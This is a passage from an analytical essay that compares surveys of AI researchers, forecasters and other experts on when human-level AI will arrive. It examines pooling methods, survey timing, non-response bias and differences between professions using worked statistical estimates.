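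How the forecasts are pooled matters more. Averaging the years doesn't work because a few people give enormous numbers. Among the 2023 respondents who named years, the mean wait for a 50% chance of HLMI was 1,310 years, while the median was 20. Another method averages the logarithms of the odds, which gives more weight to forecasts near 0% or 100%. For chances of 0.1% and 10%, it gives about 1%, compared with about 5% for an ordinary average. But it can't be used if anyone answers 0% or 100%, as many respondents did.

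That left the mean and the median of the probabilities for each year. Suppose four researchers give an event a 2% chance by 2040 and a fifth gives it 90%. The mean is about 20%, but the median is 2%. If one of those four gives it 10% by 2100 and the other researchers all give it 98%, the mean is about 80% and the median is 98%. ESPAI uses the mean, so it shows higher chances in the early years and lower chances in the late ones than the median would. Adamczewski used the median but had very little confidence that it was an improvement.

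He also pooled the answers about HLMI and FAOL, because he regards them as two ways of asking one question.

| Answers from 2023 | Pooling method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL, with equal weight | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The move from 2047 to 2073 comes mostly from adding the FAOL answers. When Adamczewski kept the two questions separate, his methods gave about the same 50% dates as the original methods. Median pooling mainly affects the ends of the curve, so the 80% date in the bottom row is earlier than the two above it.

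The pooling method doesn't explain why researchers give later dates than safety leaders. The safety leaders' 2033 is a median answer, whereas ESPAI's date comes from a curve averaged across respondents. Among the 2023 ESPAI respondents who named years, the averaged curve put HLMI 17 years away, while the median answer was 20 years. Using the median for both groups would therefore widen the gap slightly.

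Adamczewski also found that the middle half of respondents gave anything from a 1% to a 60% chance of full automation by 2048. Part of this spread comes from the different wordings, so it overstates how much the respondents disagree. He remarks that purists might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of saying that the experts disagree.

### The effect of survey dates

If ESPAI's HLMI date had kept moving at its latest pace, five years earlier every fourteen months, it would have reached about 2037 by the time the safety leaders answered in February 2026. This is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on the pace assumed. At the pace from 2016 to 2022, when the date hardly moved, it would still have been about 2042. At the pace from the summer of 2022 to October 2023, when the date moved 13 years earlier, it would have reached about 2030, before the safety leaders'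 date.

Researchers' dates may not have moved earlier in 2025. Kokotajlo and Lifland both had later medians in January 2026 than in April 2025. If ESPAI's respondents had reacted to the year's events the same way, their date would have moved past 2042.

The effects of wording and timing can also add up. In 2023 the median HLMI date among respondents who named a year was 2043. Two five-year shifts, one per fourteen-month period, would bring that to 2033, the same as the safety leaders' date. The exact match is partly luck, since people like round numbers such as 20 years and the second shift is hypothetical. Still, modest corrections are enough to close this gap, so we don't need to assume that the two groups hold different beliefs.

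Differences in the form of the question don't fully explain the twelve-year gap between ESPAI's respondents and the AI Digest panel, who answered about the same event in the same winter. Even if they account for as much as five of those years, the other seven would still be unexplained.

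## Does opinion affect who answers the survey?

The rest of the gap between ESPAI's respondents and the AI Digest panel could come from who answers the survey. Most of the researchers ESPAI invites don't answer, including about nine in ten in the 2024 round. If people who expect AGI late are more likely to answer than people who expect it early, ESPAI's date is later than the one the whole field would give, and part of the gap between researchers and forecasters comes from who answered. Critics usually suspect the opposite, that AI enthusiasts and people worried about AI answer most. In that case, the whole field would probably give a date later than ESPAI's 2042, and the gap is wider than it looks.

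### How ESPAI recruits

For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at six venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. They found email addresses for 20,066 of them, but 1,607 of the addresses didn't work. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 (15%) responded. The 2022 round, which went to a random half of the researchers who had published at two of these conferences, had a response rate of 17%.

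The organisers announced the survey in advance, then sent an invitation and at least four reminders. They also paid each respondent $50 or donated the same amount to charity. They had first tested this on two small groups, each with 5% of the addresses, by offering payment to only one. That group answered at a substantially higher rate, so they extended the offer to everybody. Payment should make a sample more typical, because it attracts people who have no interest in the subject.

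Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the organisers of the 2024 survey wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the same venues in 2023. They received 2,052 responses, a rate of 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake. The fall from 15% in 2023 may be a little smaller than it appears, because the comparable 2023 rate is 14% if the 2024 count includes dead addresses.

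Low response rates are normal for surveys of this size. Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, cites Hamilton's analysis of 199 surveys, which found a median response rate of 26% but an expected rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. This answers the complaint that ESPAI's response rate was unusually low, but it doesn't show that the people who answered think like those who didn't, since other large surveys could be biased in the same way.

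### How far non-response could move the date

Let m be the median date among the people who answer, and F(m) the share of all invited researchers whose own dates are earlier than m. Suppose people with dates before m answer at the rate p₁, and people with later dates answer at the rate p₂. By definition, half of the answers fall on each side of m, so

p₁ × F(m) = p₂ × (1 − F(m)).

The response ratio r is p₁ / p₂, or how many times as likely people with earlier dates are to answer. Dividing both sides by p₂ gives

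r × F(m) = 1 − F(m), so F(m) = 1 / (1 + r).

If people with dates earlier than the survey's median are, on average, twice as likely to answer as people with later dates, that median is the 33rd percentile of the invited population, and two-thirds of those invited expect AGI later. This holds whether willingness to answer changes gradually with a person's date or jumps at some point, because the calculation uses only the average response rate on each side of the median.

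A modest difference in behaviour is enough to produce a ratio of 2. At the 2024 response rate, it would mean that about 15% of people with earlier dates answered and about 8% of people with later ones, a difference that would be hard to notice from the outside.

To turn percentiles into years, we need to know how much researchers disagree. The next table shows what the field's real median would be at two levels of disagreement. We treat ESPAI's 2042 as a median answer 17 years away and assume that researchers' dates follow a lognormal distribution.

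| Response ratio r | Percentile of the field at the survey's median | Field's real median, log-spread 0.8 | Field's real median, log-spread 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 (later dates answer more) | 80th | 2034 | 2030 |
| 1/2 | 67th | 2037 | 2034 |
| 1 | 50th | 2042 | 2042 |
| 2 | 33rd | 2049 | 2057 |
| 4 (earlier dates answer more) | 20th | 2058 | 2085 |

Non-response could explain the whole gap with the AI Digest panel only if the field's real median were 2030. At the narrower spread, people with later dates would have to be about 15 times as likely to answer as everyone else, with response rates of about 82% against 5 or 6%. No survey of busy researchers gets 82% of any large group. To explain only the seven years that wording can't, they would still have to be about six times as likely to answer. At the wider spread, a ratio of about four would explain the full twelve years (25% against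 6 or 7%). That is possible, but it is hard to see why people who expect AGI in the 2060s would be that much more likely to respond.

The response rate limits how far this bias can shift the survey's median. If a share R of those invited answers, the worst case is that they are exactly the share R of the population with the earliest dates, or the latest. The survey's median is then the population's R/2 quantile, counted from that end, and the response ratio in the formula is 2/R − 1. This upper limit on the ratio is about 2 at a response rate of 65%, but 19 at a rate of 10%, which rules out almost nothing.

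Comparisons between rounds have the same weakness. ESPAI's date moved from 2047 to 2042 while the response rate fell by about a third. The published date would have moved by the same five years if researchers' beliefs hadn't changed but the ratio had gone from 1 to about 1.7 at the narrower spread. Some of the movement was probably real, since Grace and colleagues report that Metaculus's date also moved earlier, from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. But a five-year shift in a survey that a tenth of invitees answer isn't strong evidence by itself that beliefs changed.

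### What the checks on the 2023 respondents found

Survey organisers can't ask non-respondents when they expect AGI, but they can see who quits the survey partway through and look up public facts about people who never reply.

In 2023, 3,270 people opened the survey and 492 of them left without answering anything. The median date among those who answered was 2047. Assuming a log-spread of 0.8, the median among everyone who opened the survey would be about 2052 if all 492 would have given later dates, and about 2043 if they would all have given earlier ones. The true figure is almost certainly much closer to 2047, because people also leave surveys for reasons unrelated to their opinions.

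Of the 2,778 people who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey, compared with 73% in 2022. Most questions could be skipped, but on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. The lowest rate was 90%, for a question that asked in how many years machines would be able to do the job of an AI researcher.

Grace and colleagues also threw out roughly 1,350 of 17,793 answers to the timing questions, or about 8%, mostly because they were incomplete or gave an event a lower chance of happening by a later year than by an earlier one. They kept answers of "never" or "infinity", entering them as 100 million years. Deleting those answers as invalid numbers would have removed the most sceptical people in the sample.

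The organisers compared random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. They used public information to record each person's sex, region, citations, the year they started a PhD, and whether they worked in industry or academia. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations answered at 69% of the rate for everyone invited, and people in Asia answered at 84% of that rate.

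Region is the only factor for which the organisers found a difference both in who answered and in when respondents expected HLMI. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected it 11 years earlier than the rest. Grace applies the 84% figure to people who studied in Asia, while the paper applies it to people in Asia, but the two groups presumably overlap a good deal.

Correcting for the lower response rate among people who studied in Asia would move the survey's date about ten months earlier, which would narrow the gap with forecasters but fall far short of closing it. Of the 1,609 respondents with an HLMI forecast and a known region of study, 624, or 39%, had studied in Asia. If they answered at 84% of the base rate, their real share of the field is 39 / 0.84, or about 46%. Their forecasts were 11 years earlier, so raising their share of the sample by seven percentage points would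 produce the shift of about ten months.

The other differences don't seem to matter much, since citation count and years in the field had no significant effect on HLMI dates. However, these tests split about 200 people into four groups of 50 or 60, which are too small to reveal a difference of a few years between busy, famous researchers and the rest.

The organisers also asked people how much they had thought about when HLMI would arrive, and only 7.6% said "a great deal". If all of those people gave early dates and answered only because of the subject, removing them would move the 2047 date about two years later. This limits how much enthusiasts could have shifted the date, although a person can hold a strong opinion about AGI without having thought about it a great deal.

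These checks compare public profiles by sex, region, job and citations, so they won't detect whether opinion itself affects who answers. Two professors of the same age in the same department can disagree by fifty years about AGI, and the one who thinks the question is silly may delete the email.

### Complaints about risk and complaints about dates

ESPAI is best known for its results on human extinction. In 2023 the median respondent gave outcomes of that kind a 5% chance, or 10% on one version of the question. Grace, who has led all four rounds, replies to complaints about the survey in her *FAQ*. Most of them are about that figure, and only some of her replies are also relevant to the survey's timeline estimates.

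| Complaint | Grace's reply | Does the reply cover AGI dates? |
|---|---|---|
| Few people answered the extinction questions | The survey gave different versions to random groups, and at least 95% of respondents answered one | No, it concerns risk |
| People left in disapproval when they saw those questions | About 95% reached the end | Partly, since few people left for any reason |
| People worried about extinction answered more | The median is still 5% among those who had thought little about AI's social effects | No, it concerns risk |
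| The response rate was low | It was normal for so large a survey | Yes, but a normal rate can still hide bias |

Grace's best argument about risk is in the third row. She accepts that people in AI safety are probably more likely to take part, and says a handful wrote in to check that their colleagues had received an invitation. But the median is still 5% among people who had discussed the subject a few times at most, who are unlikely to have taken part because of it.

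The same check would be more useful for HLMI dates. The median risk estimate is hard to shift because so many people give round numbers such as 5%. Grace calculates that even if the least concerned people had left or skipped the question, the real median would be the current 45th percentile, which is also 5%. Dates are more spread out. In a lognormal distribution with a log-spread of 0.8, moving from the 50th to the 45th percentile would shorten a 24-year wait by more than two years.

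The vague invitation protects better against bias from researchers' attitudes to AI risk than from their attitudes to forecasting AI progress. It described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, so researchers who dislike talk of extinction had no obvious reason to refuse, but those who dislike speculation about future progress did. The email also linked to earlier ESPAI rounds, and by Grace's account the abstract of the 2016 paper is entirely about timelines.

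Some of the researchers invited will have recognised the organisers. In 2022 Grace tried invitations with different combinations of names and logos, including those of Oxford University and MIRI. Invitations with each logo got response rates of 8 or 9% before reminders. She admits this wasn't a careful experiment. Even in a careful one, equal rates wouldn't prove that the same kinds of people answered, since a logo could attract ten worried researchers and put off ten sceptical ones.

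There is a little direct evidence that opinion keeps some people away. In 2024 the organisers gave people who didn't want to take part a link to explain why, but only twelve of the nearly 20,000 invited used it. Two of the twelve said they declined partly to prevent the consequences of such surveys, including campaigns to slow AI down and a shift of attention from present risks to "long-term" ones.

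Grace thinks such people might conceivably be 10% of non-respondents, though she doubts it. At that share, they would have made up about 9% of everyone invited in 2024. If all of them would have given dates after 2042, and opinion didn't affect whether everyone else answered, the field's real median would be about two years later than the survey's, which would slightly widen the gap with forecasters.

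Grace suggests a better test, which is to pay some people much more than $50. A larger payment should bring in researchers who would have ignored the survey, and any difference in their dates would indicate what the remaining non-respondents think. A cheaper test would compare people who answered the first email with people who needed four reminders. If dates got later with each reminder, the people who never answered would probably have given later dates still.

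### Other surveys of AI researchers

O'Donovan and colleagues (2025) surveyed AI researchers and got 53% more respondents than ESPAI did in 2023, but only 4% of the people they contacted took part. Grace objects that they chose whom to invite in a way outsiders can't check, apparently excluded a fifth of the completed surveys, and don't seem to report any attempt to reduce or measure non-response bias. She runs a competing survey, so she isn't a neutral critic, but a large sample still doesn't make up for a low response rate. More respondents reduce random error, but not the bias that arises when people who answer differ from people who don't.

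Portfolio.hu mentions what appears to be the same survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. As Portfolio.hu notes, this doesn't contradict ESPAI, because people can think a catastrophe is fairly likely and still worry more about something else. It gives no information about when the researchers expect AGI.

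*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) is closer to ESPAI. In 2019 the researchers wrote to 2,652 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before, and 524 (20%) took part. Respondents were more often academics and had fewer citations than non-respondents. ESPAI found the same two differences four years later, so they are probably a lasting feature of these surveys. People in companies and people with long publication lists seem to have less time for questionnaires or less need for the $50 payment. The 2019 survey's dates are harder to use because it changed the definition of HLMI, and AI Impacts warns that much of its data isn't directly comparable with ESPAI's.

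The clearest example of uneven response comes from an older survey. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent the same questionnaire to four groups: people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI in Thessaloniki (PT-AI), people at two AGI conferences in Oxford, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most cited authors in AI. The dates below are for machines that can do most human jobs, a looser target than HLMI.

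| Group | Invited | Answered | Response rate | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI conference | 88 | 43 | 49% | 2048 |
| AGI conferences | 111 | 72 | 65% | 2040 |
| Greek AI association | 250 | 26 | 10% | 2050 |
| Most cited authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 2050 |
| All | 549 | 170 | 31% | 2040 |

People who had attended a conference about AGI were more than six times as likely to answer as members of a national AI association. The conference attendees made up a fifth of the people invited but 42% of those who answered, and they gave the earliest dates. Their median was 2040, at least eight years earlier than any other group's, and the pooled median was also 2040.

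As a rough correction, we can weight the four medians by how many people in each group were invited instead of how many answered. This moves their average from about 2045 to about 2048, so the uneven response made it about three years earlier. The pooled median is earlier than either average, partly because a median of many answers isn't an average of group medians, and people like round years such as 2040. The choice of groups also affected the result. A mix with twice as many Greeks as AGI enthusiasts or philosophers doesn't represent the AI field, and a different mix would have given a different date even if nobody had changed their mind.

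The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had argued since the 1960s that AI was on the wrong track, refused to take part in Müller and Bostrom's survey. He told them that the questionnaire was biased and that even formulating it was a waste of time. His refusal is a clear example of non-response bias, because he declined for the same reason he expected AI to fail, and he would presumably have given a very late date or none.

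Müller and Bostrom tried to find out whether many others were like Dreyfus. They picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from the PT-AI group and 17 from the most cited authors, and pressed them by personal email to answer, explaining that this would help to measure bias. Three did, and their dates weren't significantly different from those of the original respondents. But three answers can't settle much, because even if two-thirds of all non-respondents had dates later than the survey's median, at least two of any three picked at random would have earlier dates about a quarter of the time. The three who answered were also more willing to do so than the 25 who didn't, and so were probably less like Dreyfus.

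The Müller and Bostrom survey is the best evidence that interest in AGI affects who answers, and in that survey the bias made the date earlier. If ESPAI has a milder form of the same bias, its respondents expect AGI sooner than researchers in general do, and a survey without it would have shown a larger gap between researchers and frontier-adjacent forecasters.

### The frontier staff who aren't on the list

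Non-response concerns only people who are invited to take the survey. Many researchers at the leading AI companies probably never are, as ESPAI acknowledges, because they seldom publish at the venues it samples from. Those who are invited may also be less likely than academics to respond, if they behave like other people in industry. Underrepresenting these researchers would make the survey's date too late if they expect AGI earlier than others do.

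It makes surprisingly little difference to the median. Let the missing staff be a share u of the whole field, and let p be the share of them with dates before the survey's median. The share of the whole field with dates before that median is then

0.5 × (1 − u) + p × u = 0.5 + u × (p − 0.5).

If missing staff are 5% of the field and 80% of them have earlier dates, the share comes to 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.3, or 51.5%, which is 1.5 percentage points higher than without them. The next table repeats the calculation for larger groups, with p still at 80%. Its last column assumes that researchers' dates have a log-spread of 0.8 and that the missing staff with early dates expect AGI well before the survey's median.

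| Missing staff as a share of the field | Share of the field with dates before 2042 | How much earlier the median would be |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51.5% | Half a year |
| 10% | 53% | 1 year |
| 20% | 56% | 2 to 2½ years |
| 30% | 59% | 4 years |

Probably less than 20% of AI researchers both have access to the strongest internal systems and are missing from ESPAI's list, though the real share is unknown. Karpathy guessed that about 5,000 people can use those systems. The list has roughly 20,000 people, so if all 5,000 were researchers missing from it, they would be about a fifth of the two groups combined. But many of them must be engineers or managers, and some still publish.

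The field's median would be 2030 only if nearly half of all AI researchers were missing from the list and all of the missing researchers expected HLMI before 2030.

A median gives every answer the same weight, no matter how far it is from the middle. An employee missing from the survey who expects AGI next year would count as much as one who expects it in 2041. If a survey that everyone answered had a median of about 2041, that median wouldn't change if every frontier researcher moved their date from 2035 to 2027.

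ESPAI can be a good measure of what the whole field thinks and still provide almost no information about what people at the frontier companies think. Reweighting, the usual correction for an unbalanced sample, would help only if enough frontier staff had answered and the organisers could identify them. The label "industry" is too broad to identify them.

A random sample of just 30 frontier researchers could show whether they expect HLMI sooner than the 2024 respondents did. Suppose frontier researchers have a median wait of 5 years, with a log-spread of 0.8. The sample median would then almost always fall between about 3½ and 7 years, which is easy to distinguish from the 2024 respondents' 17 years. A random sample is hard to draw from ESPAI's list because it includes only those whose employers still let them publish. A company could more easily survey its own staff. Anthropic, for example,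 could have added ESPAI's HLMI question to its August 2026 staff survey.

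## Do the groups differ when they answer the same question?

When two groups answer the same question in the same month, any difference between their answers must come from the people rather than the wording or the date. The groups may differ in how cautious they are, what drew them into their work, what they know, or which of their members agreed to take part. A shared questionnaire can't separate these causes, but it can measure their combined effect.

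Comparing ESPAI's respondents with the AI Digest panel comes close to testing this, but different organisers ran the two surveys. LEAP allows a better comparison because its organisers send the same questionnaire to several kinds of expert at once.

### How LEAP chose its experts

Murphy and colleagues wanted to survey the people policymakers would be most likely to consult about AI. They looked for computer scientists among the most cited AI authors, sorted by age, and among people who had written top-rated conference papers. They found economists through publications, conferences and an existing panel of leading economists. For industry, they listed people who had contributed to frontier models or worked at well-funded AI companies, and for policy, they listed research staff at think tanks and similar organisations. They also invited the people on *TIME* magazine's 2023 and 2024 lists of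 the most influential people in AI, and 172 others whom invitees recommended.

By the end of the third survey, 339 experts had completed at least one.

| Group | Experts | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | 41 were professors, 30 of them at top-20 institutions |
| Industry staff | 76 | 20 worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia |
| Economists | 68 | 54 were professors |
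| Policy specialists | 119 | 75 worked at a short list of organisations that includes RAND, Brookings and Epoch AI |

The panel also included 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. The labels are based on people's current jobs, so someone the organisers found through an academic paper but who now works at an AI company counts as industry. This makes the groups easier to interpret than ESPAI's list of authors.

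LEAP's experts also put in more effort than ESPAI's. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey of five or six questions, and the median superforecaster spent 90. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, plus prizes for accuracy under a scoring rule that rewards people for reporting what they believe. The prizes should discourage people from shading their answers out of caution, but only on questions the organisers can score soon.

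### What the professions predicted

The first three surveys, in 2025, covered topics such as electricity use, drug discovery and AI's performance in mathematics. In its launch summary, the Forecasting Research Institute reported no systematic differences among computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists.

The researchers compared the groups with the Mann-Whitney U test, which pairs every person in one group with every person in the other and counts how often the person from the first group gives the higher forecast. If the groups hold the same views, this happens in about half of the pairs. A difference is usually called statistically significant if chance alone would produce a share that far from half less than 5% of the time.

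The researchers ran 408 comparisons between the four groups, 68 for each of the six pairs. Of these, 32 (7.8%) were significant. The Forecasting Research Institute called this similar to what chance would produce, which is a little generous, since chance alone would produce about 20. But the comparisons aren't independent. The same people answered many of the questions, so an accidental difference between two groups can show up in several comparisons. The results are consistent with small differences between professions, but not with large ones across every subject.

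Older surveys of AI researchers are consistent with this. Neither the 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues nor the 2023 ESPAI round found a clear difference between the dates given by academics and by people in industry. ESPAI did find a difference between researchers educated in different regions, so giving everyone the same questionnaire can reveal group differences when they are large.

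### Whether 20 frontier staff could reveal a gap

Only 20 of LEAP's experts worked at the five leading companies, which raises the question of whether the panel could have detected a difference at all. If two groups of sizes n₁ and n₂ hold the same views, the standard error of the share in the Mann-Whitney test is

√((n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12 × n₁ × n₂)).

For 20 frontier staff and 319 other experts, this is about 6.7 percentage points, so the share would have to reach about 63% to be statistically significant.

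To see what that means in years, suppose the other experts put AGI 24 years away, as LEAP's did in the spring of 2026, and that dates in each group have a log-spread of 0.8. The table gives the chance of a significant result on a single question. The last column combines the 20 frontier staff with 56 industry colleagues who answer like the other experts, because the institute compared whole professions.

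| Frontier staff's median wait | Tested alone against 319 other experts | Mixed into industry and tested against 76 computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| 19 years | 23% | 7% |
| 14 years | 79% | 18% |
| 7 years | Almost 100% | 53% |

A sample of twenty people would usually reveal a ten-year gap, but only if they were tested as a separate group. If frontier staff were counted within the industry group, their difference would go undetected on about half of the questions, even if they put AGI at 7 years instead of 24. The ratio of 24 to 7 is the same as the ratio between the forecasts of ESPAI's respondents and those of the AI Digest panel.

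The number of questions partly makes up for this weakness. Industry was one side of 204 comparisons, half the total. If frontier staff had differed from everyone else by the largest amount in the table on every subject, more than 100 of those 204 should have been significant. Only 32 comparisons in the whole set were. The smallest gap in the table would have produced about 25 significant results in total, including those due to chance, which is close to the actual number. LEAP is therefore good evidence against a huge, general difference between company staff and academics, but weak evidence against a difference of a few years. Frontier staff could also differ from others mainly about AGI itself, which those early questions seldom addressed directly.

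### AGI and eight-hour tasks

In LEAP, experts dated AGI to 2050 and superforecasters to 2047. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the experts' forecasts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The typical expert's own uncertainty, a range of 26 years, is therefore far greater than the three-year difference between the groups.

The three-year difference could also be due to chance in who answered. The standard error of a median is about 1.25s/√n, where s is the log-spread and n the number of people. With roughly 205 experts, 52 superforecasters and a log-spread of 0.8, the difference between the two medians has a standard error of about three and a half years, so a new sample of the same kinds of people could easily reverse the order.

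The groups differed more on a narrower question. The organisers asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. They also asked how long a task AI would manage at that success rate by the end of 2026, compared with 1.5 hours in April. The last column below shows how quickly task length would have to double after 2026 for both of a group's answers to hold, taking the middle of the year it named as the date for eight-hour tasks.

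| Group | Task length by the end of 2026 | Date for eight-hour tasks | Implied doubling time after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | About 15 months |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | Almost 3 years |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | More than 7 years |

The groups' forecasts for 2026 differ little and imply that task length would double every seven or eight months until the end of that year, but the groups disagreed about how soon the trend would slow down. The calculation combines medians from separate questions, so it may not describe any one person's view. Still, the earliest date here came from superforecasters, who have neither careers in AI nor access to unreleased models.

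### Economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) gave another shared questionnaire to several groups between October 2025 and February 2026. It took about eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour for up to ten hours. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 AI industry professionals, 25 AI policy professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The researchers mostly combined the industry and policy professionals into one group of 52 "AI experts", and those combined results don't show whether company staff answered differently.

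Participants read three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can handle almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, which resembles the scenario in LEAP's first survey, AI outperforms people in most cognitive and physical work. Participants then estimated the probability that a panel of experts would judge each description the best match to reality.

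| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Middle half of answers for slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% | 17–60% |
| AI experts | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% | 17–60% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% | 30–66% |
| Public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% | 20–60% |

The averages for economists and AI experts are within about two percentage points of each other in every column. In both groups, the middle half of the answers for slow progress spans more than 40 points. Karger and colleagues conclude that differences between groups are small compared with disagreement within them.

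A rough calculation puts a number on this. Let B be the variance of the four group averages and W the typical variance inside a group. Group membership then accounts for

B / (B + W)

of the variation. If we estimate W from the middle half of each group's answers and count the groups equally, the result is about 1% for the slow scenario and 3% for the rapid one. For comparison, two equal groups with dates as far apart as those of ESPAI's respondents and the AI Digest panel would give about 37%, at a log-spread of 0.8. The scales are different, since one calculation uses probabilities and the other uses waiting times, but the contrast is too large for that to matter much.

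The groups did disagree about how rapid AI progress would affect the economy. When asked to assume it, the median AI expert expected American output to grow by 5.3% a year in the late 2040s, and the median economist expected 3.5%. Karger and colleagues found that disagreement among economists about how fast AI would progress accounted for 0.3% of the variation in their growth forecasts for 2030, and disagreement about growth at a given rate of progress accounted for 16%. Nearly all of the rest was each economist's own uncertainty. Some of the 16% may really be disagreement about AI, because two people can both accept the rapid scenario and imagine different AI capabilities.

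### The same scenarios by profession

In February 2026, LEAP's panel answered a shorter version of the questionnaire, and Karger and colleagues report the computer scientists' answers separately. These separate results are more useful than the pooled AGI date for comparing professions. The figures are medians, so the rows may not add up to 100%.

| LEAP group | People | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
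| Computer scientists | 51 | 25% | 51% | 15% |
| Economists | 54 | 25% | 50% | 20% |
| Industry and policy | 126 | 20% | 55% | 23% |
| Superforecasters | 55 | 26% | 54% | 15% |
| Public | 706 | 28% | 49% | 20% |

Industry and policy specialists gave rapid progress a 23% chance by the end of 2030, and computer scientists gave it 15%. If we treat each figure as one person's chance that such AI will exist by then, and assume a log-spread of 0.8, the median dates would be about 9 and 11 years away. This two-year difference is in the usual direction but much smaller than the gaps between separate surveys. The two groups' answers also overlap heavily, with the middle half ranging from 12% to 30% for the specialists and from 10% to 25% for the computer scientists.

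However, computer scientists don't seem to avoid dramatic forecasts out of habit. Assuming rapid progress, their median forecast was for output to be growing by 5% a year around 2030, compared with 4% among industry and policy specialists and 3% among economists. Computer scientists also expected the largest fall in the share of adults in the labour force by 2050.

The answers seem to differ more between survey dates than between professions. The median economist in LEAP gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the figure in the other sample, whose survey period was mostly earlier. The median for slow progress fell from 40% to 25% among economists and from about 40% to 26% among superforecasters. The two surveys had different participants, so part of the change may come from recruitment.

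The format of these surveys may also have hidden some disagreement. Participants saw historical figures next to the economic questions, and Karger and colleagues think participants may have relied on those figures too much. LEAP's organisers also supply background information. If company staff usually expect faster progress because they know figures that others don't, giving everybody the same figures removes part of the difference. The scenario question asked what a panel of experts would conclude, and an engineer and a professor who disagree about AI can easily agree about that.

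### Why superforecasters aren't always later

In the study by Karger and colleagues, superforecasters gave slow progress a higher chance than any other group did, but LEAP's superforecasters later gave a slightly earlier AGI date than its experts. Sampling error in the AGI medians may fully explain this contrast, but the two results also differ in other ways.

Superforecasters have raised their estimates of AI's impact faster than experts have. LEAP participants were asked twice, about nine months apart, to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale of technologies, where a credit card is level 7 and electricity is level 8. Among people who answered both times, the average superforecaster's rating rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the average expert's from 7.86 to 8.06, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. By the spring of 2026, the gap between the two groups had shrunk by more than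 half.

Superforecasters are also more doubtful about how quickly people will use AI than about what it will be able to do. In LEAP's first surveys, the median expert expected driverless cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030, while the median superforecaster expected 8%. Across all the forecasts in those surveys with a clear direction, superforecasters expected less progress than experts in 26% and more in 4%. In the study by Karger and colleagues, superforecasters expected AI to assist with 33% of working hours in 2050 even after rapid progress, while economists expected 62%. LEAP's definition of AGI requires a product to be on sale but does not require wide adoption.

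A forecaster can give a low chance of rapid progress by 2030 and still have an early median. Someone whose median for AGI is 21 years away, with a log-spread of 0.6, gives it about a 1% chance within five years. Someone whose median is 24 years away but who is much less certain, with a log-spread of 0.9, gives it about 4%. The person with the earlier median therefore looks more conservative on every question about the near future.

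### Recruitment by job and recruitment by interest

LEAP's results make it hard to defend a simple contrast between academics and forecasters. Professors and company staff answer much alike, and a panel of skilled forecasters gives dates in the 2040s. Organisers reached the AI Digest panel and the safety leaders through an interest in AI's progress or its dangers, whereas LEAP's organisers started from people's jobs. If dates depend mostly on the circles people belong to, each profession will contain a mixture of early and late dates, and the professions will give similar answers overall even though their members disagree.

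LEAP is also subject to such selection, because its organisers chose which experts counted as prominent and those experts chose whether to join. About 3.5% of the people on the industry list took part, compared with 8.5% on the lists of computer scientists and economists and 11% on the policy list. Response rates could be higher than this, because the organisers may not have invited everyone on the longer lists. Murphy and colleagues found that staff of top AI labs made up 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents. People with ties to Effective Altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources towards improving the world, made up 14% of invitees and 28% of respondents. The researchers defined these ties loosely, counting anyone whose work focuses on AI safety or catastrophic risks.

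By these figures, people with such ties were about 2.4 times as likely to respond as other invitees, and lab staff about 0.4 times as likely. If both groups expect AGI early, the two biases push the results in opposite directions. The researchers corrected for them by reweighting the answers, which cut the share with Effective Altruism ties to 12% and raised the share of lab staff to 16%. Their main results hardly changed.

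That is reassuring about the totals, but it doesn't show that these people think like everyone else. Suppose 70% of those with Effective Altruism ties give dates earlier than the panel's median. Reducing their share from 28% to 12% would make a 24-year median only about two years later. If 80% of lab staff give early dates, doubling their weight would then make it about one year earlier. Weighting also can't correct for differences between the lab staff who joined and those who didn't, and an engineer willing to spend time on a questionnaire every month may not be typical of the company.

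The panel could provide a better test of the idea that the circles people move in matter more than their jobs. If 28% of the 339 experts have Effective Altruism ties, that is about 95 people, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about six years between their AGI dates and those of the other experts. The Forecasting Research Institute also plans to search the forecasts for "schools of thought", clusters of people who give similar answers across many questions. If these clusters cut across the four professions, they would explain why experts disagree so much even though the professions hardly differ.

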